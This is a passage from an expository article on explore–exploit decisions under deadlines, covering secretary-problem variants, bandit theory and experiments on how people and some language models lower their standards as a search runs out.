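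A sequence is regular if the sum of the amounts from each round onwards, divided by the same sum starting one round earlier, never rises from one round to the next. When the deadline is unknown, the amount for each night is the chance that the visitor is still in town. If the visitor expects *M* more dinners, including tonight's, then tonight's makes up 1/*M* of the total and the ratio is 1 − 1/*M*. The sequence is therefore regular if the expected number of dinners left never goes up as the stay continues.

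The expected number of nights left never rises if the hazard rate never falls. It can rise for a stay that is equally likely to last two or 20 nights, where the expected number left is 11 at the start, 10 after the first night, and 18 after the second if the stay continues. In Feynman's problem, a hazard rate that never falls also means that a diner who stops exploring never starts again, because the threshold never rises if the expected number of dinners left never does.

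The appeal of unfamiliar arms doesn't depend on this condition. Yu (2011), in *Structural Properties of Bayesian Bandits with Exponential Family Distributions*, proved for many common kinds of payoff that knowing less about an arm never lowers the total the player can expect, provided the arm's expected payoff stays the same. The proof works for any pattern of weights, including those produced by a falling hazard rate.

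### An unknown number of applicants

In the secretary problem, an interviewer who doesn't know the number of applicants faces an extra risk, because any applicant they reject may be the last. Presman and Sonin solved this version in 1972 for an interviewer who knows the probability of each possible number of applicants.

Suppose the number of applicants is equally likely to be anything from one to some maximum, and the interviewer skips a share *x* of that maximum. If the actual number is a share *y* of the maximum, and *y* is greater than *x*, the usual formula gives a success probability of (*x*/*y*) log(*y*/*x*). If *y* is smaller than *x*, the interviewer hires nobody and fails. Averaging over *y* gives a success probability of *x*(log *x*)²/2, which is highest, at 27%, when *x* is 1/*e*², or 13.5%.

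With a maximum of 100 applicants, the interviewer should skip the first 13 or 14. About 50 will come on average, and an interviewer who knew that exactly 50 were coming would skip 18, so the interviewer should skip fewer when the number is uncertain. The same 13.5% and 27% appeared earlier for a searcher who earns a point in every round in which the chosen object is still the best so far, because the two problems are equivalent. The interviewer succeeds if the person hired is the best so far when applicants stop coming. If they are equally likely to stop after any round, the chance of success is the average share of rounds in which that person is the best so far.

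Other goals suffer too. Goldenshluger, Malinovsky and Zeevi (2019), in *A Unified Approach for Solving Sequential Selection Problems*, collect the results for long runs.

| Goal | Number of applicants known | Any number up to a maximum, equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| Hire the best | 37% success | 27% success |
| Hire the best or the second best | 57% success | 40% success |
| Hire the best average rank | Rank of 3.9 | Rank worsens without limit as the maximum grows |

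Some kinds of uncertainty do less damage. Bayón, Fortuny and colleagues (2018) note in *The Best-or-Worst and the Postdoc problems with random number of candidates* that if the number of candidates follows a Poisson distribution with a large average, the interviewer should skip a number of candidates equal to about 37% of that average, and succeeds about 37% of the time. A Poisson number with an average of 100 usually falls between 80 and 120, so the interviewer knows roughly when the run will end.

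Presman and Sonin also found that the best rule may require the interviewer to stop accepting records and later start again. Bayón and colleagues give an example with a 99% chance of 100 applicants and a 1% chance of 1,000. If the 100th applicant is a record, the interviewer should hire them, because the chance that they are the best overall is more than 99%. If the 101st is a record, the interviewer should reject them, because there must now be 1,000 applicants and the 37% rule means hiring no one before about the 369th. As in the stay of two or 20 nights, getting past the likely end makes a long future certain, so the search starts again.

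The ranges of positions in which the interviewer should hire are called *stopping islands*, and some distributions produce infinitely many of them. *Secretary Problems with Random Number of Candidates* (Zhang and Jaillet, 2023) proves that a much simpler rule with one well-chosen cut-off always achieves at least 1/*e* of the best possible chance of success. An interviewer who has only records of past runs can learn a nearly optimal rule from them. The number of records needed depends mainly on how close to optimal the rule must be, and hardly at all on the maximum possible number of applicants.

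But even the best possible chance can be very low. Zhang and Jaillet describe a distribution, constructed by Abdel-Hamid, Bather and Trustrum in 1982, under which no rule has a chance of success above 1/(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*), where *n* is the largest possible number of applicants. This limit is 19% when *n* is 100 and 7% when it is a million. The distribution leaves the rough size of the applicant pool almost completely uncertain, since the number of applicants is about as likely to be between 10 and 20 as between 1,000 and 2,000. Hiring the first applicant is then as good as any other rule.

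### Waiting by the clock

An employer who doesn't know how many people will apply may still know when applications tend to arrive. Bruss (1984) showed in *A Unified Approach to a Class of Best Choice Problems* that this knowledge is enough to restore the 37% guarantee. In his model, each applicant arrives at a random time, independently of the others, and the employer knows how these times are distributed but nothing about the number of applicants.

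The interviewer should wait until each applicant has had a 1/*e* chance of arriving, and then hire the next one who is better than everyone before. If applications arrive evenly over 30 days, this means waiting for the first 11 days. About 37% of a large group will have arrived by then, whatever its size, so the interviewer can follow the 37% rule without knowing how many people will apply. *On the 1/e-strategy for the best-choice problem under no information* (Bruss, 2020) gives a formula for the strategy's probability of success with any number of applicants.

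| Applicants | Success when waiting by the clock | Success when the number is known |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 100% |
| 2 | 43% | 50% |
| 5 | 37.2% | 43.3% |
| 10 | 36.8% | 39.9% |

The chance of success never falls below 1/*e*, and no rule can guarantee more, since even an interviewer who knows the number of applicants does no better when there are very many. In *A Unified Approach to a Class of Optimal Selection Problems* (1987), Bruss and Samuels extended the approach to goals other than hiring the best applicant. They concluded that when the distribution of arrival times is known, not knowing the number of applicants becomes "almost irrelevant".

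This conclusion depends on knowing the length of the period. An employer who might have to close the search at any moment can't tell when 37% of the time has passed. Stewart's earlier model, in *The Secretary Problem with an Unknown Number of Options*, has no fixed closing date, but it still assumes a particular distribution of arrival times.

Waiting until 37% of the period has passed isn't always best once the interviewer takes account of how many applicants have arrived. In 1983, Bruss asked whether this rule is optimal for an interviewer with no information about the number of applicants, and in 2020 withdrew a paper on the question after finding an error. Bruss and Rogers (2020), in *Answer to an open question concerning the 1/e-strategy for best choice*, then proved that it is not. They assumed that arrivals so far predict arrivals to come, so that if one applicant has come in the first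 third of the period, the interviewer expects two more. Suppose the first applicant arrives just before the 37% mark. Hiring them succeeds 58% of the time, while following the rule succeeds only 29% of the time. A quiet start suggests that few applicants are still to come, so the interviewer should settle sooner.

Sometimes the number of opportunities is known, but not which of them will be the last good one. Bruss devised the *odds algorithm* for this case in 2000. Suppose a visitor has ten nights, each with an independent 20% chance of a clear sky, and wants to go stargazing on the last clear night. The odds of a clear sky each night are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The algorithm adds these odds backwards from the final night until they reach 1, which takes four nights here. The visitor should therefore skip the first six nights and go out on the first clear night after that. This will be the last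 clear night 41% of the time.

The secretary problem is a special case, in which the interviewer wants to stop at the last record. Applicant *k* is a record with probability 1/*k*, so the odds are 1/(*k* − 1), and adding them up from the last applicant backwards gives the usual cut-off. The stargazer should wait until the last four nights whether the stay is ten nights or 100, because the odds are the same every night. In the secretary problem, records become rarer, so the interviewer has to start accepting them much earlier.

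## When does a near deadline not reduce exploration?

In Feynman's restaurant problem, the visitor gives up the same amount by trying a new place on any night, but has less to gain from it when fewer nights remain. A near deadline need not reduce exploration if trying something new gives up no reward, if a discovery is worth the same whenever it comes, or if old knowledge goes out of date.

### When only the final choice counts

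Suppose the visitor has ten nights in Feynman's city and only the last dinner matters, because they are taking a client out that night. The visitor should try a different place on each of the first nine nights, then return to the best one, which has an average quality of 0.90. The ninth try raises that average only from 0.89, but a bad meal that night does no harm, so the visitor should try a new place however good the best one so far is.

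If all ten dinners count, the visitor should settle much sooner, after trying about three places on average.

| Plan for ten nights | Average total | Average quality of the last dinner |
|---|---|---|
| Follow Feynman's thresholds | 7.39 | 0.84 |
| Try nine places, then return to the best | 5.40 | 0.90 |

In *best-arm identification*, the player tries to find the best arm, and only the final pick counts. Statisticians often measure success by *simple regret*, the gap between the best arm's average payoff and that of the arm the player finally picks. *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz, 2008) contrasts trials for a severe disease with tests of a face cream. Patients in the disease trial suffer if they get the worse treatment, so every round counts. A cosmetics company can test several formulas before it sells any, and cares only about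 the one it launches. *Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Audibert, Bubeck and Munos, 2010) gives the example of a mobile phone that has a moment to test noisy channels before a call starts, when only the quality of the call matters.

When payoffs are noisy, a player can't minimize both total regret and simple regret over a long run. Bubeck and colleagues proved that, with three or more arms that each either succeed or fail on a given try, a stronger guarantee on total regret means a weaker one on simple regret. The best arm may start with a run of failures, and a player who is keeping total regret low will seldom try it again. An arm that succeeds half the time has a 1 in 128 chance of failing its first seven tries, but almost no chance of failing 50 in a row. Players who keep total regret as low as possible try weak-looking arms only about log *T* times in *T* rounds, so their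 chance of a wrong final pick shrinks slowly as the run gets longer. If they divide the rounds equally among the arms, that chance shrinks exponentially.

This result applies only to long runs. In shorter ones, an equal split can do worse than a rule designed for total reward, because it spends too many rounds on arms that are clearly bad. Audibert and colleagues proposed Successive Rejects, a method that drops the worst-looking arm at the end of each phase. With four arms and 100 rounds, the player tries each arm 16 times and drops one, then tries the other three five more times each and drops another. The player then tries the last two ten more times each, and so is still testing both equally when the rounds run out.

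Some problems involve both goals. *SHPRR* (2026) studies a player who searches for the best arm but may lose only a limited amount of reward along the way, compared with a trusted baseline. Results that beat the baseline replenish this allowance. The player therefore has to consider rewards during the search, even though the aim is a good final pick.

Even when exploring doesn't reduce reward, it can take effort. In an experiment described in *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty*, 194 people sampled cards from different tables without pay, then earned money for answering questions about the decks. They usually chose the table they knew less about. But on about a fifth of trials, when they knew very little about either table, they tended to choose the more familiar one. They also made these choices faster, which fits the explanation that they were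 saving mental effort.

### When each look costs money or effort

In *Cognitive Models of Optimal Sequential Search with Recall*, Bhatia, He and colleagues (2021) gave people 35 closed boxes, each holding between 100 and 999 gems, with every number equally likely. Opening a box cost a fixed number of gems. Players could open as many boxes as they liked and then keep the gems from any one they had opened.

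If opening a box costs 10 gems, a player should stop after finding about 865. With 850 gems in hand, opening one more box brings an average gain of 12.4, which exceeds the cost even if that box is the last one. With 880, the average gain is only 7.9, so the player should stop even if 34 boxes remain. The threshold is about 957 gems when opening a box costs 1 gem and 700 when it costs 50, but it does not depend on how many boxes are left. Christian and colleagues contrast this constant threshold with the falling one in Feynman's problem.

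The threshold is constant for two reasons. The player collects the gems only once, so a good box is worth as much on the last look as on the first. The player can also go back to an earlier box, so looking further never risks losing the best one found so far.

Lee and Li's *Sequential Search with Adaptive Intensity* gives an example in which the deadline's effect depends on recall, the ability to return to an earlier find. An oil firm has a licence to explore a field for four months. The value of each find is evenly spread between 0 and 1, and each unit of exploration costs 0.1. With recall, the firm should stop exploring once it has a find worth about 0.59, however many months remain. Without recall, the threshold is lower and falls from 0.54 with four months left to 0.47 in the last month.

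Even when each look has a cost, the horizon still matters if the searcher will use the discovery repeatedly. Suppose a visitor can learn a restaurant's exact quality from a guide who charges the equivalent of 0.1 points per restaurant, and can ask about several in one evening. With *n* dinners left, one more report brings an average gain of *n*(1 − *b*)²/2, where *b* is the quality of the best place so far. The visitor should therefore stop asking once *b* reaches 1 − √(0.2/*n*), which is 0.86 for a stay of ten nights and 0.55 for one night. The visitor would do all the searching on the first evening instead of gradually tapering it off, but a shorter stay would still justify less of it.

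The threshold can also change if the searcher doesn't know how good the options are in general. *Bayesian Rational Search Engine User* (Ma, 2026) models someone who incurs a fixed cost to inspect each search result and learns about the quality of the whole page along the way. This user should stop when the best result so far exceeds the estimated average for the page by a margin that depends on how many results the user has inspected.

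### When exploration runs alongside use

If a friend tries a new restaurant and reports its exact quality, the visitor can keep eating at the favourite. With a favourite of 0.75, each report adds an average of 0.031 to the quality of every later dinner. The report is worth less as fewer nights remain, but the visitor gives up nothing to get it, so it is useful at any time before the last dinner.

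If the friend's dinner counts too, exploration has a downside again, but more people share the benefit. Suppose ten friends have two nights left and their favourite place has a quality of 0.75. Sending one of them to a new place lowers that person's expected quality tonight by 0.25 but raises the expected total for all ten tomorrow by 0.31, so they should send someone. A visitor travelling alone would gain only 0.031 tomorrow and should stay with the favourite. With two nights left, a group of ten should send someone to a new place if the favourite is below 0.77, while a person alone should explore only if it is below 0.59. On the last night, nobody in the group has a reason to explore.

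Exploration can even increase near a deadline if the searcher can examine several options at once. In Lee and Li's example, a firm chooses how much to explore each month, where one unit of exploration equals one random draw and fractions of a unit are allowed. If the firm can't return to earlier finds and hasn't yet found one worth keeping, the best amount rises from 0.73 units in the first month to 0.92 in the second, 1.27 in the third and 2.16 in the last. Early on, the firm can explore a little and then explore more later only if the results are poor, but in the last month it has to do all its remaining exploration at once.

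For the same reason, a month of access becomes more valuable as the licence runs out. A firm that has no finds yet, and can return to any it makes, would pay only 0.011 to have four months instead of three, because without the fourth it could explore more intensively in the other three. It would pay 0.467 to have one month instead of none. Lee and Li proved that when the firm can return to earlier finds, the optimal amount of exploration also rises towards the deadline, as long as its best find stays the same. A better find reduces that amount, so actual exploration may rise or fall from month to month.

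### When the options change

In restless bandit problems, an option can change while the player isn't choosing it, as when a restaurant gets a new chef. What the player knows about an option goes out of date unless they try it again, so they have to keep exploring.

Navarro and Newell (2014), in *Information versus reward in a changing world*, studied this with a machine that shows a blue or red light on each trial, with one colour more likely than the other. The player can watch, which reveals the colour but earns nothing, or bet on a colour, which wins or loses a point but hides the result until the end of the game. If the more likely colour never changes, the player should watch until confident which it is, then bet on it for the rest of the game. If it can change, the player's confidence falls with every bet. Say a player is 90% sure that blue is more likely, and on each trial there is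 a 5% chance that the more likely colour is chosen again at random. After ten trials without watching, the player can be only 74% sure.

Navarro and Newell compared two simulated players in a 50-trial example game. Both bet only when at least 75% confident, but one assumed the machine never changed and the other assumed it had a 5% chance of changing on each trial.

| | Player who assumes no change | Player who assumes change |
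|---|---|---|
| Machine stays the same | 29 points | 21 points |
| Machine changes | −11 points | 15 points |

Checking unnecessarily lost 8 points, while failing to check lost 26. This is only one example, but it shows why someone unsure whether the options are stable may want to keep checking.

The deadline still matters, because watching on the last trial can't improve any later bet. In an experiment with 108 people, those whose machines could change watched less than the others in the first ten trials and more in the remaining 40. Both groups watched least towards the end.

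A long horizon also adds less value when the options can change. If each restaurant has a 5% chance of changing after every night, a discovery lasts for about 20 dinners on average, whether the visitor has 100 nights left or 1,000. With 20 nights left, it lasts for about 13 dinners on average, and with five nights left, about 4.5. The deadline therefore has little effect on a discovery's value until it is close enough to shorten the time the discovery is useful.

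### When results arrive late

Delayed results make a deadline matter sooner. Online advertisers often face this problem, because a customer may see an advert today and buy the product weeks later.

Suppose that in Feynman's problem each score arrives *d* nights late, and the visitor eats at the favourite while waiting. The visitor gives up the same expected score on the night they try a new place, but can use the result on *d* fewer nights. The threshold for trying one is therefore the same as it would be with *n* − *d* nights left and no delay. With ten nights left, a five-night delay lowers the threshold from 0.76 to 0.69. A nine-night delay lowers it to 0.50, the same as on the last night, because the visitor will have gone home before they can use the result.

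Delayed feedback reduces the value of exploration even when exploring sacrifices no reward. If only the tenth dinner counts and scores arrive three nights late, the visitor can use the scores from only the first six places. The best of these has an average quality of 0.86, compared with 0.90 for the best of nine. Trying new places on the seventh, eighth and ninth nights does no harm, but it can't improve the final choice.

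Delay also makes the best strategy harder to calculate, because the best choice depends on which tests are still running as well as on what the player already knows. Guha and Munagala (2013), in *Approximation Algorithms for Bayesian Multi-Armed Bandit Problems*, explain that standard index rules, such as the Gittins index, are not optimal when results are delayed or when only the choice after the last test counts. They developed methods for both problems that guarantee at least a fixed fraction of the best possible expected reward, however long the run is.

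| Condition | What happens as the deadline approaches |
|---|---|
| Only the final choice counts | Exploration continues until just before that choice |
| Each look has a fixed cost, the searcher keeps one find, and earlier finds remain available | The threshold stays the same |
| Someone else explores at no cost to the user | Exploration is worthwhile until the last use |
| The searcher can examine several options at once | Exploration can increase |
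| The options change | Checking continues, but falls near the end |
| Results arrive late | Exploration stops being useful earlier |

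## Do people explore less when fewer choices remain?

In most experiments designed to test this, people explore less when fewer choices remain. They explore less in short games than in long ones, and less late in a run than early. But they don't follow the optimal rules closely. In Feynman's restaurant problem, people lower their thresholds at a steady rate, whereas the optimal threshold falls faster and faster. They also respond to the share of the run that is left, although only the number of rounds left should matter. Neither habit lowers their total reward much.

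### Short games and long games

Wilson and colleagues introduced the Horizon Task in *Humans use directed and random exploration to solve the explore-exploit dilemma* (2014). Participants play many games, each with two new slot machines. Each play gives between 1 and 100 points, varying around the machine's average with a standard deviation of 8. The two machines have different averages, which stay fixed during a game.

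The experimenters dictate the first four plays. In "unequal" games the player plays one machine once and the other three times, and in "equal" games each machine twice. The player then makes either one or six free choices, and knows from the start how many.

Researchers use unequal and equal games to separate two kinds of exploration. *Directed exploration* means deliberately choosing the lesser-known option. *Random exploration* means choosing more variably, so that chance sometimes leads to an option that looks worse. Suppose that in an unequal game one machine paid 48 on its only play and the other has averaged 50 over three. A player who picks the first machine may be seeking information, because a second play of it would teach the player more than a fourth play of the other. In an equal game, the player has seen each machine the same number of times. Picking the one with the lower average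 brings no more information than picking the other, so researchers count that choice as random exploration.

One-choice games serve as the baseline for both measures, so only an increase in six-choice games counts as exploration.

Researchers dictate the first four plays because people left to themselves mostly play the machine that pays better. The machine they know less about is then usually also the one that looks worse, so a researcher can't tell whether someone who picks it wants information or is choosing erratically. Dictating the plays breaks the link between how well players know a machine and how good it looks, but only for the first free choice. After that, what players know again depends on what they chose. Researchers therefore compare the first free choice in long games with the only free choice in short ones, because the evidence is the same in both and the games differ only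 in how many choices remain.

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *The dynamics of explore–exploit decisions*, set out the model that researchers usually fit to these choices. The chance of choosing the left machine is

1/(1 + e^(−(*R* + *AI* + *B*)/(√2 *σ*))).

Here *R* is the left machine's lead in average payout so far, and *B* is any general preference for the left side. *I* is 1 if the left machine is the lesser-known one, −1 if the right machine is, and 0 in equal games.

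*A* is the information bonus, measured in points. A player with a bonus of 5 and no side preference is equally likely to choose either machine when the lesser-known one trails by 5 points. The last term, *σ*, measures variability. In an equal game, a player picks a machine that leads by 10 points 80% of the time if *σ* is 5 and 67% of the time if *σ* is 10. Among the 46 people whose choices Feng and colleagues analysed, both *A* and *σ* were clearly higher in six-choice games.

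The theory predicts the rise in *A*, since a lesser-known arm deserves a larger bonus when more rounds remain. It doesn't predict the rise in *σ*, because a player who could work out the best choice by backward induction would never need to choose at random. But people can't do that calculation in their heads, and choosing a little more randomly early in a long game is an easy way to try options they would otherwise ignore.

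### What the replications found

In *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions*, Wang and Wilson (2026) repeated the experiment with 65 people, who played an average of more than 150 games each. Participants again chose both the lesser-known machine and the lower-paying machine more often in longer games.

Wang and Wilson also tested whether the extra variability was random. A player might react consistently to certain patterns of payouts that the model leaves out, and this would look like noise. So they showed players each game twice, several minutes apart, with the same four opening plays and payouts. A player with a consistent rule would make the same choice both times, but people changed their choice more often in long games than in short ones. Wang and Wilson estimate that consistent reactions to the payouts explain at least 14% of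 the variability, which leaves up to 86% that may be random.

Luo and colleagues used neural networks, which can detect patterns that the usual model misses, to predict choices in a much larger pooled dataset of 1,392 participants and about 1.27 million trials. The networks predicted choices better overall, but choices in long games were still harder to predict than those in short games. The extra variability therefore doesn't come just from using an overly simple model.

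People's choices could become more variable because they decide on less evidence or because differences in payouts sway them less. Feng and colleagues used response times to separate these explanations, since deciding on less evidence should make people noticeably quicker. Both factors changed in long games, but the weaker influence of payouts had by far the larger effect.

The horizon also matters in a task with a different design. In *Cortical Microstructural Variations Correlate With Individual Differences in Gamified Exploration–Exploitation Behaviours*, Tyrer, Nikolova and colleagues (2026) had 122 people try to pick the biggest apples from three trees. Participants had seen up to three apples from some trees and none from another, and could pick either once or six times. With six picks, they chose more randomly and more often tried the tree they knew nothing about.

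### Does exploring pay in the Horizon Task?

A serious objection to the Horizon Task is that directed exploration may not increase players' earnings. In *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality*, Witte, Thalmann and Schulz (2025) gave 175 people three bandit tasks on two occasions six weeks apart. They also worked out which strategies would have earned the most, and found that in the Horizon Task, a stronger preference for the machine players knew less about made no difference to earnings.

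The four dictated plays had already revealed so much that another play of the lesser-known machine rarely helped. With the payouts that Witte and colleagues used, choosing that machine on the first free play of a long game never changed which machine looked better. With payouts from an earlier experiment by other researchers, it did so in 12.5% of unequal long games, but about a quarter of those changes were for the worse, so the extra play improved the player's judgment in only 9.3% of these games.

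A rough calculation with the task's usual noise also suggests that exploring gains the player little. Suppose both machines have averaged 50, one over a single play and the other over three, and the player has no other information. One more play typically moves the estimate by 5.7 points for the lesser-known machine and 2.3 for the other. If the player then sticks with whichever looks better, the extra play adds about 11 points over the five remaining choices if it was on the lesser-known machine, and about 5 if it was on the other. Trying the lesser-known machine therefore gains less than 7 points more, in a game where six choices yield about 300. If that machine trails by more than about 4 points, trying it loses more than it gains, and in most games the gap between the two averages is wider than that.

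The Horizon Task shows that the horizon affects people's choices, but it can't show that they explore because they have correctly judged what information is worth. In both of Witte and colleagues' sessions, participants given the same evidence chose the lesser-known machine more often in long games than in short ones. They may have been following a rule of thumb, such as trying new things when there is time, which works in many settings but brings no benefit in this task.

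Witte and colleagues go further and argue that participants weren't seeking information at all. In short games, participants avoided the lesser-known machine. In long games, they only slightly preferred it in the first session and had no clear preference in the second. In Witte and colleagues' view, a long horizon makes people less wary of the unknown without making them want to investigate it. But someone with a constant dislike of uncertainty and an information bonus that grows with the horizon would make the same choices, because the two would roughly cancel out in long games. Choices in this task therefore can't distinguish the two explanations, but both imply that people explore less when the horizon is short.

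The results for random exploration were less consistent. Choices were more variable in long games in the first session but not in the second. Individual scores were also unstable between sessions, with agreement of 0.30 for directed exploration and about 0.11 for random exploration, on a scale where 1 means that people keep the same relative positions. The Horizon Task is therefore much better for measuring group behavior than for identifying which people explore most.

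Witte and colleagues acknowledge that their changes to the task may have contributed to this. They used 80 games instead of the original 160 and hid earlier payouts, so players had to remember them. Neither change affects their point about earnings, which concerns the payouts and also mostly held in the other researchers' set.

### Lowering standards during a run

Researchers who use the Horizon Task analyse only the first free choice, so the task can't show how exploration changes as a deadline approaches. Versions of Feynman's restaurant problem can show this, because what players find at one restaurant doesn't change what they know about the ones they haven't tried.

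In 2019, Song, Bnaya and Ma tested a version in which qualities followed a bell curve and the length of the stay varied. According to Christian and colleagues, players' thresholds fell in a straight line, and the results fit a line based on the proportion of the stay remaining.

Sang and colleagues had 191 students each play 30 games using a face-down deck of cards with values from 1 to 99, all equally likely. Each game had 20 turns. On each turn, students could flip a new card and score its value, or score again with a card they had already flipped.

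The students explored on 27% of turns, while the optimal strategy would have explored on 19% with the same cards. They settled on a card for good at about turn 7.6 on average, compared with turn 5.1 for the optimal strategy. Even so, they scored 1,528 points per game, 96% of the optimal strategy's 1,595.

The students' choices fit a falling threshold better than a constant one. As a game went on, they became more willing to settle for a card of any given value, and on the last turn they reused an old card in 95% of games. But when Sang and colleagues asked them afterwards what card they would have settled for at six stages of the game, their average answer hardly changed across these stages. The students either didn't notice that they were lowering their standards or were using another rule that produces similar choices.

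People explore too little in some tasks. Sang and colleagues describe a 1997 experiment by Seale and Rapoport in which people played the secretary problem 100 times with 40 options. They tended to stop too early, and picked the best option 30% of the time. Their success rate rose from 26% in the first half of the games to 35% in the second, largely because they learned to search longer. In the card game, each flip gives points as well as information, which may encourage people to keep exploring.

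People also lower their standards steadily when they can't go back to an earlier option. In an experiment by Baumann and colleagues, which Christian and colleagues discuss, people saw ten airline ticket prices one at a time and had to accept one. The optimal threshold for accepting a ticket changes along a curve over the sequence, but a threshold that changed by the same amount with each ticket best described people's choices.

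### One stay per person

People who play the same game dozens of times can learn from their scores what works. Christian and colleagues wanted to know what people do without practice, so each of their 2,520 American participants played only once. Participants imagined living in a city for 7, 14 or 28 nights. Each night they clicked on a new restaurant in a grid or went back to one they had tried, and they earned a bonus proportional to their total score.

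The four cities had the triangular, uniform, exponential and power-law distributions of restaurant quality that Christian and colleagues analysed mathematically. The average score in each city was 50. Before starting, participants saw the scores of 84 restaurants from a city of the same kind, and a separate test confirmed that people could tell the four kinds apart from a sample of that size.

The experiment needed a special method to measure the lowest score people would accept late in a stay. Most people find a good restaurant in the first week and keep going back to it, so their later choices reveal almost nothing about that threshold. In the even city, the optimal threshold on the last night is 50. On a 28-night stay, someone who tries a new place every night has less than a one in 100 million chance of reaching the last night without having found anything above 50.

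Christian and colleagues therefore put a hidden cap on the scores of new restaurants during the early part of most stays. The cap lasted from none of the stay to six-sevenths of it, depending on the group. While it applied, every new restaurant scored below the optimal threshold for that night, so it was never right to settle for one immediately. On the second night of a 28-night stay in the even city, for example, the cap was 84. Someone who found an 80 that night should have kept exploring until about 16 nights were left and then gone back to it. The night they actually went back shows how quickly their standards were falling.

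The cap could also exaggerate the fall. Someone who sees a long run of mediocre restaurants may reasonably suspect that the city is worse than the 84 examples suggested. If they lower their standards for that reason, the change will look like an effect of the deadline.

People's thresholds fell linearly as the proportion of nights left shrank. A single slope fitted all 12 combinations of city and length of stay, and only the height of the line differed. The line was highest in the exponential and power-law cities, where outstanding restaurants exist, lower in the even city and lowest in the triangular one, as in the optimal solution.

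People were therefore right to be choosier in cities with more to find, but they didn't adjust how fast their standards fell. The optimal threshold falls much further in the power-law city than in the triangular one, because it starts higher and ends at 50 in both. But the fitted lines for the four cities stay the same distance apart even on the last night, when the kind of city should no longer matter.

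People also responded to the length of the stay in a way the theory doesn't predict. With six nights left in the even city, the optimal threshold is 71 whether the stay is 7 nights long or 28, but people set a higher threshold when the stay was 7 nights. At the same proportion of the stay, people on longer stays had lower thresholds, although they should have had higher ones because they had more nights left. This experiment is good evidence that people lower their standards during a run, but it doesn't show that they set higher standards when the whole run is longer. The evidence that longer runs lead to more exploration at the start comes mainly from the Horizon Task.

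On the first few nights, participants explored even more than the straight line predicts. Christian and colleagues suggest that people playing only once may be reluctant to commit to the first good restaurant they find. The thresholds that Song and colleagues and Sang and colleagues found in repeated games don't show this extra early exploration, so it may disappear with practice.

Christian and colleagues measured scores using only the participants who never faced a cap, 30 for each combination of city and length of stay. Their average scores were close to the optimum, and part of the remaining gap came from inconsistent choices. The best straight-line threshold scores almost exactly as well as the optimal curve.

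But a player can ignore the deadline and still score well, so high scores don't prove that people respond well to it. On a seven-night stay in the even city, someone who always held out for at least 65, even on the last night, would average about 489 points, compared with 491 for the optimal thresholds. In the card game, Sang and colleagues found that a fixed threshold of 79 achieved 99.8% of the optimal score. Evidence that people respond to the deadline therefore has to come from their choices, and because a poor response loses so few points, they have little reason to improve it.

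### Language models

*CogBench* (2024), a set of psychology experiments for testing language models, includes the Horizon Task. *Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared six models with people on two other bandit tasks. Three of the models were "thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. In a simple two-armed task with ten rounds, these models showed about as much directed and random exploration as 45 human players. In a 300-round task with four arms whose average payoffs kept drifting, their directed exploration was less effective than that of 31 people, although their regret was similar in some cases. All six models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, so current models may behave differently. Each task had a fixed number of rounds, so the comparison doesn't show whether the models would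 have explored less in a shorter game.

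## Do people lower their standards because of the deadline or for other reasons?

People may settle for less near a deadline because a better option would have less time to pay off. They may also do it because they are tired of looking or already have something good. Standards and exploration can fall in much the same way whatever the cause, so researchers have tried to separate the causes. They have asked people to state their standards, removed the deadline, or compared decisions about options with the same track record. The deadline does seem to matter, but several well-known declines have other explanations.

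### What the length of a search reveals

In job-search theory, the reservation wage falls as a fixed deadline approaches. In *Laboratory Experiments with a Finite-Horizon Job-Search Model*, Cox and Oaxaca (1989) found that people searched for about as long, and earned about as much, as this theory predicts.

But a much cruder rule predicts the length of a search about as well. In 1992, Cox and Oaxaca considered someone who accepts any wage of at least 6, on a scale from 1 to 10, until the last period and then accepts anything, so the deadline has no effect until it arrives. This rule was consistent with the length of 74.8% of 1,080 searches, compared with 76.1% for the rule that gives the highest average income. Most searches end well before the deadline, so we can learn little from their length about what people would accept close to it. In one set of 20-period searches, only one person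 was still looking in the last seven periods.

Cox and Oaxaca therefore asked 30 students before each period to state the lowest wage they would accept, and held them to it. The stated wages fitted neither the income-maximising rule nor the crude one. Except for those of the one late searcher, they fitted a theory in which people dislike risk and so accept lower wages than someone who cares only about average income.

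This supports the theory less than it seems to. The test only checked whether average stated wages were clearly above the income-maximising ones in any period. Students who stated the same low wage throughout would also have passed, at least until the income-maximising wage fell below it. The students' wages didn't fit a constant standard of 6, but a different constant might fit. The experiment shows that students set lower standards than the income-maximising rule, but not that they lowered them because time was running out. Standards can be low for other reasons. *Gender Differences in Reservation Wages in Search Experiments* (2023), for example, reports that women set reservation wages 14 to 18% lower than men's in the laboratory.

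*Sequential Search with a Price Freeze Option* (Marcu and Noussair, 2022) varied the deadline in an experiment where people searched for a good price. In some versions, they could also pay a fee to hold an offer while they kept searching. Differences in search length between the versions, including those with longer and shorter deadlines, matched the theory. The prices at which people accepted, held or rejected an offer also followed the predicted pattern. Search length alone would be weak evidence, because someone with a constant standard would also search longer on average if a later deadline cut off fewer searches. The theory did better than alternatives in which people dislike risk, anticipate regret, count money already spent or underestimate how many periods are left. People tended to stop slightly too early, but this cost them little.

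### Standards that fall without a deadline

Brown, Flinn and Schotter (2009) removed the deadline in *Real-Time Search in the Laboratory and the Market*. In their experiment, 38 New York University students waited at computers for job offers that arrived at random times. Waiting cost a small amount per second, and the value of any payment shrank by about 3% for each second before the student accepted an offer. Conditions didn't change during a search, so the best reservation wage (the lowest offer a student should accept) was constant. Students had to state their reservation wage before seeing each offer, and the computer accepted anything higher.

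The first minimum the students stated was on average only 2% above the optimum. But in searches with at least two offers, they lowered their minimum by an average of 4.16 experimental dollars between the first offer and the one they accepted, a large drop given that the optimum averaged 13.42.

When the students started the next search under the same conditions, they raised their minimum by nearly as much as they had lowered it during the previous one. If they had lowered it because they had learned that good offers were rare, they should have kept it low.

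Brown and colleagues tested two other groups to find the cause. One waited for offers but paid nothing, while the other paid for offers but received them at once. Standards fell over time in both groups, but more than twice as steeply in the group that had to wait. Brown and colleagues conclude that waiting feels more burdensome the longer it goes on. If so, it makes sense to accept less as the search continues, even without a deadline. This wouldn't follow if the burden of waiting stayed constant.

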